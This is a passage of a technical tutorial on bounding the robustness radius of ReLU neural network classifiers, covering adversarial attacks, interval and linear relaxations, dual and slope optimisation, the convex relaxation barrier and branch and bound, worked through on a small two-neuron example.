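# Anytime lower and upper bounds on neural network robustness, and when unfinished results can be used

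## What is being bounded, and what an anytime answer says

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. A small change to the input, sometimes too small for a person to notice, can switch the class. The robustness radius of a classifier at a given input is the distance from that input to the nearest one that the network classifies differently. Computing it exactly usually takes too long, so people compute lower and upper bounds instead. A lower bound is a distance within which every input has been proved to keep the same class, and an upper bound is the distance to a known input that the network classifies differently. An anytime algorithm keeps both bounds and tightens them as it runs, so stopping it at any time gives a valid interval for the radius.

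### Neurons, margins and distances

The networks pass their input through layers of neurons to compute one score per class, then pick the class with the highest score. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies a fixed function to the result. Most of the verification literature uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A ReLU neuron is called active in the first case and inactive in the second, and it is linear in both. If the state of every neuron is fixed, the whole network becomes a linear function, which is easy to minimise.

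The problem is difficult because the states change as the input moves. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) sorts the neurons, for a given region of inputs, into those that are always active, those that are always inactive, and those that could be either. Neurons in the last group are usually called "unstable", and they cause the difficulty.

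The margin m(x) at an input x is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. A positive margin means the network classifies x correctly, and a margin of zero (a tie) or less counts as a misclassification. With ten classes, the margin is the smallest of nine differences, one for each rival class, and a program can bound them one at a time. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the standard method, which subtracts the rival's last-layer weights from those of the correct class, so that the network has a single output, and checks whether a lower bound on that output is above zero.

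"Distance" can be measured in several ways. The ℓ∞ distance between two inputs is the largest change to any single element, the ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, and the ℓ0 distance is the number of elements that differ. For an image with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, each pixel can change by up to 0.1 within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1, while at most three pixels can change, to any value, within an ℓ0 distance of 3. The set of inputs within a given distance of the original is called a "ball" whatever its shape, which for ℓ∞ is a square in two dimensions and a cube in three.

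An adversarial example is an input near the original one that the network classifies differently. If x0 is the original input, and the network gets it right, the robustness radius is

r = the smallest ‖x − x0‖ among all x with m(x) ≤ 0.

This quantity has other names. Weng and colleagues call it the minimum adversarial distortion. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, call it the maximum safe radius. Their 2018 definition uses a ball without its boundary, whereas the conference version by Ruan and colleagues includes the boundary. The difference hardly matters for ℓ∞ or ℓ2, but for ℓ0 it changes the value by one pixel. If the nearest adversarial example changes four pixels, the robustness radius is 4, but the largest number of changes that is always safe is 3.

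### An example with an exact answer

A network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons is small enough to solve by hand. Take the original input to be (0, 0), measure distance in ℓ∞, and let the margin be

m(x) = 1 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2).

One can read this as a two-class classifier where the correct class always scores 1 and the other class scores the sum of the two neurons' outputs. At the original input both neurons output 0, so the margin is 1.

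We can find the lowest margin when x1 and x2 both lie between −ε and ε by considering four cases, because each of the two neurons is either active or inactive.

| Active neurons | Margin | Cannot be lower than |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| first only | 1 − x1 − x2 | 1 − 2ε |
| second only | 1 − x1 + x2 | 1 − 2ε |
| both | 1 − 2x1 | 1 − 2ε |

At the point (ε, 0), both neurons output ε, so the margin attains 1 − 2ε. The smallest margin at distance ε is therefore exactly 1 − 2ε. It is positive for every ε below 0.5 and reaches zero at 0.5, where (0.5, 0) is an adversarial example, so the exact robustness radius is 0.5.

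The ℓ2 radius also happens to be 0.5, because (0.5, 0) is 0.5 away in ℓ2 and a point's ℓ2 distance is never smaller than its ℓ∞ distance. The ℓ0 radius is 1, since changing x1 alone is enough.

### Two quantities that both get "lower bounds"

Papers in this field bound two different things, and it is easy to mistake a bound on one for a bound on the other. One quantity is the smallest margin at a fixed distance:

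M(ε) = the smallest m(x) among all x with ‖x − x0‖ ≤ ε.

This is a difference of scores and can be negative. The other quantity, the radius r, is a distance. In the example, M(ε) = 1 − 2ε and r = 0.5.

A positive lower bound on the margin gives a lower bound on the radius. Suppose a program proves that M(ε) ≥ b for some b above zero. Then every input within ε has a positive margin, so none of them is adversarial and the nearest adversarial example is further away than ε. This makes ε a lower bound on the radius, regardless of the size of b. For example, at ε = 0.3 the true smallest margin is 0.4, and proving a margin of at least 0.01 gives the same bound on the radius as proving one of at least 0.39.

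Looseness in the margin bound matters near the radius. For example, a method whose bounds are always 0.3 too low gives 0.1 at ε = 0.3, where the true smallest margin is 0.4, and this proves robustness at that ε. At ε = 0.45, where the true smallest margin is 0.1, the method gives −0.2. A negative lower bound on the margin neither proves robustness nor provides evidence of an adversarial example. Likewise, an attack that only gets the margin down to 0.05 gives no upper bound on the radius. An upper bound requires an actual input with margin zero or less, and it equals the distance to that input, which may be well below ε.

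*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) defines the two problems separately. A robustness query checks whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed ε. The radius task is to find a lower and an upper bound that differ by at most a chosen precision. A program can tackle this task by running many queries, raising the lower bound with each proof and reducing the upper bound with each adversarial example.

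*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) had already done this on a small scale, with a network from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tested five distances at each of five inputs. At one input it found an adversarial example within 0.05 and proved that none exists within 0.025, so the radius lies between those two numbers. At another it proved that none exists within 0.1, the largest distance tested, which gives a lower bound but no upper bound.

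### Sound, complete and anytime

A verifier is a program that tries either to prove that no adversarial example exists within a given distance or to find one. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) defines it as a function that returns 1 for a proof of robustness, −1 for a counterexample, and 0 for an inconclusive run.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a region safe when the region contains an adversarial example. It is complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns 0 is sound. Completeness sets no time limit. Katz and colleagues prove that their method is sound and complete, but their program timed out on some of the properties they tested.

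What an anytime algorithm adds is a useful result when the stop comes early. Stop a complete verifier halfway through a query at ε = 0.3 and the result is a timeout, which leaves the status of 0.3 open. An anytime algorithm for the radius, stopped at the same moment, returns the best interval so far. (An anytime algorithm for the margin is a different tool. Its two numbers may close in steadily on M(0.3), but they settle nothing about the radius until one of them settles the sign.)

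Ruan and colleagues give the definition that the rest of the subject can lean on. For a single input it asks for a rising sequence of lower bounds and a falling sequence of upper bounds, with the true value always between them:

l1 ≤ l2 ≤ … ≤ r ≤ … ≤ u2 ≤ u1.

When interrupted, the algorithm returns the centre of the current interval, (l + u)/2, and its half-width, (u − l)/2. For the collision-avoidance input with bounds 0.025 and 0.05, the centre is 0.0375 and the half-width is 0.0125. Ruan and colleagues treat the centre as the current estimate and the half-width as its error bound, but the definition doesn't make the true radius more likely to be near the centre than near an end. In the example network, bounds of 0.4 and 0.5 give a centre of 0.45, while the true radius is at one end of the interval.

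A reported half-width may actually be the full gap between the bounds, so it is worth checking. Ruan and colleagues report that the half-width fell from 26 to 1 in one round for an image whose first upper bound was 27 pixels. With a lower bound of 1, 26 is the full gap, and the half-width by their own formula would be 13.

The definition also distinguishes bounds that never get worse from bounds that strictly improve. A sequence of bounds never gets worse if each lower bound is at least as high as the one before it and each upper bound is at least as low. Any program can guarantee this by remembering the best bounds it has found. Strict improvement is a much stronger property because every step must tighten the bound until it equals the true value, which rules out long stretches with no change.

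Ruan and colleagues compute their bounds by searching ever larger groups of pixels, and they describe the bounds as "gradually, but strictly" improving. For the upper bounds, they prove only that they never rise and that they eventually reach the true value, so a user of such an algorithm may see rounds in which the upper bound does not change.

Even bounds that improve at every step may never reach the true value. In the example network, the lower bounds 0.3, 0.35, 0.375 and so on keep improving, but each increase is half the previous one, so they never exceed 0.4.

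### Why not just compute it?

Most papers here cite Katz and colleagues' proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether some input that satisfies one set of linear constraints leads to an output that satisfies another. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that can be checked quickly. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class.

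The proof encodes 3-SAT in a ReLU network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether all clauses in a list can be true at once, where a clause is true if at least one of its three alternatives q1, q2 and q3 is true. A single ReLU can compute 1 − max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3), which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The sum of these values can reach the number of clauses exactly when all the clauses can be true at once.

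Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found two gaps in this argument. It did not show that the certificate stays short, and its way of forcing inputs to behave like 0s and 1s did not quite work. They repaired both, so the theorem stands, and they showed that one hidden layer and one output are enough for hardness. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) similarly shows that deciding whether the output of a network with one hidden layer can ever be positive is NP-complete.

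An adversarial example certifies an upper bound on robustness, and running the network on it once is enough to check it. Lower bounds may not be as easy to check, because nobody knows a comparably short certificate that works in general for the absence of adversarial examples.

Computing the exact radius is at least as hard as answering the queries, because comparing the radius with ε answers the query at any ε. For ℓ0, Ruan and colleagues offer a separate proof of NP-hardness, but their appendix derives the running time of a grid search, which does not rule out a fast algorithm. Their claim is still correct, because once every element may change, the ℓ0 ball is the whole input space and the query becomes the ordinary verification problem.

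Verification can be slow because there may be many combinations of neuron states to check. The table for the example network had four rows because two neurons have four combinations of states. With n unstable neurons there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, and the collision-avoidance networks have 300 neurons each. Many combinations never occur, so one can instead count the regions on which the network is actually linear. For a network with ℓ layers, d inputs and at most n neurons in each hidden layer, that number grows at most like n to the power (ℓ − 1)d. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that going through these regions one by one is essentially the best possible method in the worst case, under a standard assumption about how hard 3-SAT is. The count is about n² for two inputs and one hidden layer, which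 is manageable, but with the 784 pixels of a small digit image there are far too many regions to go through.

Approximating the true radius is also hard. Weng and colleagues prove that for the ℓ1 distance, the sum of all the absolute changes, no fast algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of about ln n of the true radius on every network unless P = NP, where n is the number of neurons. Fast lower bounds can still be closer on particular networks, and theirs came within a factor of two or three of the exact value on small ones.

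All of these are worst-case theorems. They show that some networks defeat any fast exact method, but not how common such networks are. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) shows that the hardness does not depend on weights lining up exactly. He adds a little random noise to every weight of a network built from a logic problem, and proves that no sound and complete verifier has a polynomial expected running time on every network perturbed in this way, unless fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP. Soltanalian states explicitly that this does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

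For trained networks, the evidence has to come from running the programs, and it is mixed. Katz and colleagues expected their program to be slow in the worst case, but its running time was often reasonable in practice because it could leave many neurons unsplit. The time still depended heavily on the distance being checked. At one input, a proof took 6 seconds for a distance of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for 0.1. Nine years later, Elsaleh and colleagues tried to find the ℓ∞ radius to within 0.001 for 1,000 images of handwritten digits on a fully connected benchmark network. The standard search finished 160 images before the timeout and their improved version finished 185, so for more than four-fifths of the images the radius was still not known to that precision.

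## Getting a first upper and lower bound in seconds

Computing a first interval for the robustness radius takes far less computation than finding the exact value. For the upper bound, a program searches for an adversarial example and measures its distance from the original input. For the lower bound, it replaces the network with an easier-to-analyze approximation that allows every output the network can produce and more, then proves that even this approximation has no adversarial example within some distance. Both calculations are quick because neither checks the combinations of neuron states one by one.

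### Searching for an adversarial example

An attack is a program that searches for adversarial examples. Most attacks use the gradient of the margin, which gives the rate at which the margin changes as each element of the input changes. The best-known attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), works within a fixed distance ε:

1. Start at the original input or at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin, or of a similar score, at the current point.
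3. Take a small step that lowers the margin. For ℓ∞, this usually means changing every element by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. If the new point has left the ball or the valid range of inputs, move it back to the nearest point inside both.
5. Run the network on the new point to see whether the margin is zero or less, and return to step 2 until the steps run out.

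The example network's margin is 1 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2). Suppose an attack with ε = 0.8 starts at (0.1, 0). Both neurons are active there, so the margin is 1 − 2x1 and every step increases x1. The attack ends at (0.8, 0), on the edge of the ball, where the margin is −0.6. This point is an adversarial example at distance 0.8, so the radius is at most 0.8.

PGD minimizes the margin, not the distance, so the adversarial example it finds is often further from the original input than necessary. The remedy that takes the least compute is to move the example back towards that input. On the line from (0, 0) to (0.8, 0), the halfway point (0.4, 0) has margin 0.2 and isn't adversarial. The point (0.6, 0) has margin −0.2, which reduces the upper bound to 0.6, and (0.5, 0) has margin 0, which reduces it to 0.5. The failed trial at 0.4 gives no lower bound, because it tests only one of the points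 at that distance.

The upper bound has reached the true radius here, but along a different line it might not have. If the attack had found (0.5, 0.75) instead, where the margin is −0.25, the same procedure would have ended at (0.4, 0.6) with an upper bound of 0.6.

A minimum-distance attack (or minimum-norm attack) changes ε as it searches. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) adapts a version of PGD to do this. The attack starts with an estimate of the distance at which the margin would reach zero if it kept falling at its current rate. After each success it shrinks the ball towards the distance of the closest adversarial example so far, and after each failure it expands the ball. One can also run an ordinary fixed-distance attack at several values of ε and search for the smallest one at which it succeeds.

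### Why the upper bound is valid and never rises

The radius is the smallest distance to any adversarial example, so the distance to any particular one is an upper bound. To check the bound, it is enough to run the network on the example, confirm that the margin is zero or less and the input is in the valid range, and measure the distance, though rounding errors can affect even this check. A bug in the search for the example can make the bound looser but not wrong, provided that the final check is right.

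The upper bound never rises as long as the program keeps the nearest example it has found. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) points out that many attack implementations instead return the last example they reached, which may not be the nearest. The benchmark tracks the attack from outside and keeps the nearest example.

An attack of this kind cannot show that its upper bound has reached the radius, because it tries only a finite number of points and may have missed a closer adversarial example. A long period without improvement is weak evidence, since the search may be stuck. In the example network, both neurons are inactive in the left-hand quarter of the ball, so the margin is 1 everywhere there and the gradient is zero. An attack that starts at (−0.1, 0) will stay there however long it runs. This is one reason attacks use several random starting points.

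Gradient search does come with a guarantee in some special cases. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, prove that for a network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, a simple gradient iteration converges to the worst input in an ℓ2 ball if the ball is small enough. They say that these assumptions are strong and that the result does not immediately apply to most practical situations. ReLU isn't smooth, so the theorem does not cover the networks discussed here.

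### How close attacks get

Since the true radius is usually unknown, people compare attacks with each other. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. Their "optimality" score compares the distance an attack finds for each image with the shortest distance found by any of the attacks. An attack scores 100% only if it matches the shortest distance every time, and none did. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, the best average scores were 98.4% for ℓ0, 93.2% for ℓ1, 92.9% for ℓ2 and 97.6% for ℓ∞.

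The choice of software can matter more than the choice of attack. Cinà and colleagues ran APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, from several libraries. On CIFAR-10, its ℓ1 score was 90.9% with the original code and about 26% with another library, which by default restarted the attack five times and used up its passes before trying smaller distances. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, the ℓ∞ score was 39.1% with the original code and 97% with another library's version, which used a different objective to guide the search. Anyone who gets a surprisingly large upper bound should therefore try a second implementation before concluding that the network is robust.

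Combining attacks helps, because different attacks work best on different images. Scionis and colleagues built combinations with budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. They chose the combinations using 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per network. Most of the improvement came in the first 4,000 passes. Raising the budget from 4,000 to 12,000 increased the average optimality from 97.83% to 98.94% for ℓ1, from 98.83% to 99.56% for ℓ2, and from 99.29% to 99.57% for ℓ∞.

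These percentages are relative to the best result from the same pool of attacks, so 99.57% does not mean that the upper bounds are within half a percent of the radius. In the same experiments, the 12,000-pass combination had an ℓ∞ optimality of 99.37% on one ImageNet network, but failed to find an adversarial example within 4/255 for 33.1% of the images. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that works at a fixed distance, failed on only 32.2%. The combination therefore missed an adversarial example within 4/255 for at least nine of the 1,000 images. Every attack in the pool also relies on gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that it does not faithfully evaluate networks that obscure their gradients.

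Upper bounds alone can't establish which of two networks is more robust. Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new network if its results after 4,000 passes are already worse than those of an established network after 12,000, because more passes can only make the new network look weaker. That is true, but a better attack could also lower the established network's upper bounds, perhaps below the new network's. The rule is a sensible way to save time, but it doesn't prove that the rejected network is less robust.

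### A lower bound from intervals

The simplest way to get a lower bound is interval propagation, which computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer. If each input to a neuron lies in a known range, the neuron's weighted sum is smallest when inputs with positive weights are at the bottom of their ranges and inputs with negative weights are at the top, and largest in the opposite case. Applying ReLU to these two sums gives the range of the neuron's output, which becomes an input range for the next layer. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

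In the example network, x1 and x2 lie between −ε and ε, so x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie between −2ε and 2ε. After ReLU, each neuron's output is between 0 and 2ε. The margin is 1 minus the two outputs, so it is at least

1 − 2ε − 2ε = 1 − 4ε.

This is positive for every ε below 0.25, so no adversarial example is closer than 0.25.

The true smallest margin is 1 − 2ε. The interval bound differs because the interval calculation doesn't account for how neurons depend on each other. The first neuron outputs 2ε only at (ε, ε) and the second only at (ε, −ε), so no input makes both output 2ε, but the calculation includes that case. In a deep network this happens at every layer, and the ranges can become very wide.

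### A lower bound from straight lines

To keep track of some of these dependencies, one can bound each neuron's output by straight lines instead of constants. Let z be the input to an unstable ReLU neuron, y its output, and l and u the lower and upper ends of the range of z, with l below 0 and u above 0. The triangle relaxation replaces the equation y = ReLU(z) by three inequalities:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

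The last inequality comes from the line joining the two ends of the ReLU graph, from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together the inequalities enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph between l and u. Neurons that are always active or always inactive need no relaxation.

Every constraint is now linear, so finding the smallest margin is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. Every real input satisfies the constraints, and so do many combinations of values that no input produces. The minimum is therefore a lower bound on the true smallest margin.

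With l = −2ε and u = 2ε, the upper line in the example network is y ≤ z/2 + ε. Adding the lines for the two neurons gives

y1 + y2 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + ε + (x1 − x2)/2 + ε = x1 + 2ε ≤ 3ε.

The margin is therefore at least 1 − 3ε, which raises the lower bound on the radius from 0.25 to 1/3. The bound improves because x2 raises one neuron's input and lowers the other's, and its terms cancel when the two lines are added. The attack gives an upper bound of 0.5, so the radius is between 1/3 and 0.5.

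Solving a linear program is slow for a large network. A faster method, backward bound propagation, starts from the margin and works back towards the input:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each unstable ReLU by one line. Use a line below the ReLU if its weight in the sum is positive, and a line above it if the weight is negative, so that the result never exceeds the true margin.
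3. Substitute the formula for each neuron's input in terms of the previous layer, and collect the terms.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain, in an expression of the form a·x + b.
5. Take the minimum over the ball. For ℓ∞ it is a·x0 + b minus ε times the sum of the absolute values in a. For ℓ2, the length of a replaces that sum.

In the example network, the expression is 1 − 2ε − x1. Its coefficients are −1 and 0, so the minimum is 1 − 2ε − ε = 1 − 3ε, the same as the linear program gives. In deeper networks this method is usually looser, because it bounds each neuron from below with a single line, while the linear program can use both lower sides of the triangle.

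The lines depend on l and u, so the program needs a range for every hidden neuron before it can bound the margin. It can get one by treating the neuron as if it were the output and applying the same procedure to the layers before it. This requires two bounds per neuron, and *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) notes that computing them can easily take up most of the running time. People therefore tend to use a fast method for the hidden ranges and a slower one only for the margin.

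Fast-Lin, an early version of backward propagation by Weng and colleagues, draws the lower line parallel to the upper one, with slope u/(u − l). On larger networks, its bounds on the radius were usually within about 10% of those from linear programming, and it ran 33 to 14,000 times faster. It handled networks with more than 10,000 neurons in tens of seconds on a single processor core. CROWN and DeepPoly, which soon followed, choose the lower line's slope separately for each neuron and obtain tighter bounds.

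All these methods are sound but incomplete. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) states this for interval propagation and CROWN.

### Tightening the lower bound step by step

The methods so far compute one bound and stop. Dvijotham and colleagues turned the calculation into an anytime algorithm by using Lagrange multipliers, which are adjustable prices for breaking an equation. (They bound the largest violation of a property from above, which for robustness is the same as bounding the smallest margin from below.)

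The example network shows how this works. The input z1 of the first neuron has to equal x1 + x2, and the input z2 of the second has to equal x1 − x2. The method drops both equations, so z1 and z2 can take any values between −2ε and 2ε, and adds a charge to the margin:

μ(z1 − x1 − x2) + μ(z2 − x1 + x2).

In general each equation has its own multiplier, but by symmetry one value μ is enough here. For a real input, both brackets are zero, so the μ term is zero too. The true smallest margin is therefore still among the values the program minimises over, and the minimum can't be above it. This holds for every μ, so any choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound.

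The minimisation is also easy, because each variable can now be treated separately. For μ between 0 and 1, each neuron contributes the minimum of μz − ReLU(z), which is −2ε times the larger of μ and 1 − μ. The inputs contribute the minimum of −2μx1, which is −2με. Adding these to the constant 1 gives the following bounds.

| Multiplier μ | Lower bound on the margin | Lower bound on the radius |
|---|---|---|
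| 0 | 1 − 4ε | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 1 − 3.5ε | 0.286 |
| 0.5 | 1 − 3ε | 0.333 |
| 0.75 | 1 − 4.5ε | 0.222 |

An optimiser that starts at μ = 0 begins with the interval bound and climbs towards the triangle bound. The bound remains valid if the optimiser stops early or goes too far and makes it worse, so the program only has to keep the best one. Dvijotham and colleagues point out that the same method can tighten the ranges of hidden neurons and can stop early there too.

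The method bounds the margin at a fixed ε, so stopping early may not prove anything about that ε. At ε = 0.3, the lower bound is −0.2 when the multiplier μ is 0, −0.05 when μ = 0.25, and 0.1 when μ = 0.5. Stopping at μ = 0.25 leaves robustness at ε = 0.3 unproved because the bound is still negative. The result can still be useful, since the same μ proves robustness at ε = 0.28.

De Palma and colleagues explain that backward propagation is the same calculation with one particular choice of multipliers. In the example network this choice is μ = 0.5, which is already the best. In deeper networks it usually isn't the best, and further optimisation improves the bound. De Palma and colleagues also rearrange the problem so that, for ReLU networks, each bound reached during optimisation is at least as tight as the corresponding one from the 2018 method, although both methods converge to the same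 value.

Adjusting the slopes of the lines can also improve the bound. Any line y = αz with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU graph, so every such slope gives a valid lower bound on the ReLU. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treats the slopes as variables and improves them by gradient steps, a method now known as α-CROWN.

The slopes make no difference in the example network, because both neurons have negative weights and only the upper lines matter. A network with one input shows their effect. Let the original input be 0, let x lie between −1 and 1, and let the margin be

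m(x) = 0.4 + ReLU(x) − 0.3·ReLU(x + 1).

The second neuron is always active in this range, so the margin equals 0.1 + ReLU(x) − 0.3x, and its true minimum is 0.1, at x = 0. Replacing ReLU(x) with αx gives 0.1 + (α − 0.3)x, which is at least 0.1 − |α − 0.3|. This lower bound is −0.2 for a slope of 0, −0.6 for a slope of 1, and −0.1 for Fast-Lin's slope of 0.5, so none of these slopes proves robustness. An optimiser that starts at α = 0 and increases α in steps of 0.1 gets bounds of −0.2, −0.1, 0 and 0.1, the last of which equals the true minimum.

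In a real network, α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of all unstable neurons at once. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes this as a loop. The program computes starting ranges by interval propagation, propagates the bounds with the current slopes, takes a gradient step, and resets any slope that is no longer between 0 and 1. With zero steps and a simple rule for the initial slopes, the result is DeepPoly. Each extra step requires one more full backward pass.

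Changing the slopes in early layers also narrows the ranges of neurons in later layers, which makes their triangles smaller. A linear program for the margin can't do this, because it takes the ranges as fixed. Xu and colleagues show a case where α-CROWN started well below the linear program's bound and soon overtook it, and they put the cost at one or two orders of magnitude less time. There is no guarantee that the gradient steps find the best slopes. (Anyone implementing the method should note that the paper's formula for the lower bound prints a minimum over the slopes where it needs a maximum.)

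### Where the improvement stops

Running these optimisers for longer does not necessarily bring the lower bound up to the true value. In the example network at ε = 0.4, the true smallest margin is 0.2, but the triangle relaxation's minimum is −0.2. The dual method therefore converges to −0.2, and the lower bound on the radius stays at 1/3.

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) show that this limit applies to every method that relaxes each activation function separately. They prove that the best bound from the relaxed problem equals the best bound from the multipliers, so a better optimiser can reach this value sooner but can't exceed it. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It also applies to α-CROWN, which can give tighter bounds than a linear program with loose hidden ranges, but not tighter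 than one whose hidden ranges come from solving a linear program for every neuron in turn.

To see how much the barrier matters in practice, Salman and colleagues solved all those linear programs on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 years of processor time. One of their tests used a small network trained in the ordinary way on handwritten digits, with an ℓ∞ distance of 0.03. A fast propagation method failed to prove robustness for 75.85% of the test images. Solving the relaxation exactly reduced this to 65.70%, while an exact verifier with an hour per problem reduced it to 48.67%. So at least 17% of the images were provably robust, but no method subject to the barrier could prove it.

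They also compared bounds on the radius, though for only ten images from each dataset. On the digits, the upper bounds from PGD were 1.5 to 5 times the lower bounds for networks with ordinary or adversarial training. The relaxation isn't necessarily responsible for all of that gap, since PGD may have missed closer adversarial examples. For networks trained to optimise a relaxed bound, the ratio was below 1.5. A large initial gap may therefore reflect how the network was trained as much as how robust it is.

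Salman and colleagues list several ways the relaxation loses information. It treats the ranges of neurons in the same layer as independent, loose ranges in early layers make later ones looser, and every unstable neuron adds its own error. Splitting an unstable neuron into its active and inactive cases removes that neuron's error but leaves two problems to solve instead of one.

One can also get past the barrier without splitting, by using tighter inequalities. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) does this one neuron at a time, with inequalities that use the neuron's separate inputs and not just their weighted sum. In the example network, two such inequalities are

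ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ ε + x2 and ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ ε − x2.

Both inequalities hold throughout the ball. Adding them cancels x2 and shows that the two outputs sum to at most 2ε. The margin is therefore at least 1 − 2ε. This bound is exact, and it raises the lower bound on the radius to 0.5. Larger networks have far more possible inequalities of this kind, and no small set of them is likely to give the exact answer.

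Other methods get still tighter bounds by writing inequalities that involve several neurons at once, but doing this for the whole network takes a lot of computation. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, do it for only a few neurons, which they choose with the same rules that verifiers use to decide which neuron to split. They added this method to Marabou, an established verifier, and tested it on fully connected networks for handwritten digits. With the addition, Marabou solved 49% more queries and its running time fell by 17%.

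## Tightening the bounds by splitting the problem

Branch and bound overcomes the convex relaxation barrier by repeatedly splitting the problem. It maintains lower and upper bounds on the smallest margin throughout. Each split replaces one problem with two, so the number of problems can grow exponentially.

### Branch and bound

The algorithm takes a fixed distance ε and looks for M(ε), the smallest margin in the ball. It keeps a global upper bound U and a global lower bound L on M(ε), along with a list of open parts, which are regions of the ball that may still contain the smallest margin.

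1. Start with the whole ball as the only open part. Compute a lower bound on its margin with a relaxation, and set U to the margin at some input in the ball, such as one from an attack.
2. Pick an open part and split it in two.
3. Compute a lower bound on the margin in each new part.
4. Run the network on an input or two from each new part, and reduce U if one of them has a lower margin.
5. Discard every part whose lower bound is at least U, since it can't contain anything better than the best input so far.
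6. Set L to the smallest lower bound among the open parts, or to U if none remain.
7. Return to step 2 until L equals U or the time runs out.

The two bounds are valid no matter when the program stops. The margin is at least L everywhere in the open parts and at least U in the discarded ones, and some known input has margin U, so M(ε) lies between L and U.

Step 4 needs inputs to try, and the relaxation provides them with almost no extra computation. Backward bound propagation ends with a linear expression a·x + b that never exceeds the margin. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, take the input that minimizes this expression. For an ℓ∞ ball, they set each element to the bottom of its range if its coefficient is positive and to the top if it is negative. They then run the real network on that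 input. If the margin is zero or less, the input is an adversarial example. Otherwise, it still gives a value for U and marks a place where the relaxation is too loose.

U never rises, because the program keeps the best input. L never falls if the lower bound for each part is at least as tight as the bound for the problem it came from. De Palma and colleagues state that this is always the case. It is true if the part's relaxation lies inside the original one, but some verifiers choose new slopes for every part, and then the bound can drop. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, measured how often this happens in α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2024. The bound fell in 3.4% of the steps from a part to one of its halves in a digit-recognition network with four layers of 256 neurons, and in at most 0.3% in the four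 other networks they tested.

A program can keep these drops from reaching L by using the parent's bound for a part whenever the part's own bound is lower. The parent's bound holds for every input in the parent, including those in the part.

### Splitting inputs and splitting neurons

An input split divides the range of one input element, usually in half. Each part is a smaller box, so the neurons' ranges shrink and the relaxation gets tighter. Input splitting works for any kind of network, but it works well when there are few inputs. Halving each input once makes 32 parts with five inputs, but 2⁷⁸⁴ parts with the 784 pixels of a small digit image.

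A neuron split divides the problem at an unstable neuron with input z into one part where z ≥ 0 and another where z ≤ 0. The neuron outputs z in the first part and 0 in the second. Neuron splitting must end because the network has finitely many neurons. Once every neuron in a part has a fixed state, the margin is linear there and a linear program finds its exact minimum.

Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, cite earlier experiments in which splitting neurons was the better choice for large networks. De Palma and colleagues say this already holds for convolutional networks with around a thousand neurons. Nearly all recent work on image classifiers splits neurons.

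### The example network at ε = 0.4

The example network's margin is 1 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), and its true minimum at ε = 0.4 is 0.2. Interval propagation gives a lower bound of −0.6, and the triangle relaxation gives −0.2, so neither proves robustness at this distance.

The triangle bound is 0.2 − x1, which is lowest along the whole right-hand edge of the square, where x1 = 0.4. The search therefore starts with L = −0.2. Running the network at one corner of that edge, (0.4, −0.4), gives a margin of 0.2, so U starts at 0.2, which is already the exact answer.

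Now split the first neuron. In the active part it outputs x1 + x2, while the second neuron still needs its upper line, (x1 − x2)/2 + 0.4. The margin is then at least

1 − (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2)/2 − 0.4 = 0.6 − 1.5x1 − 0.5x2,

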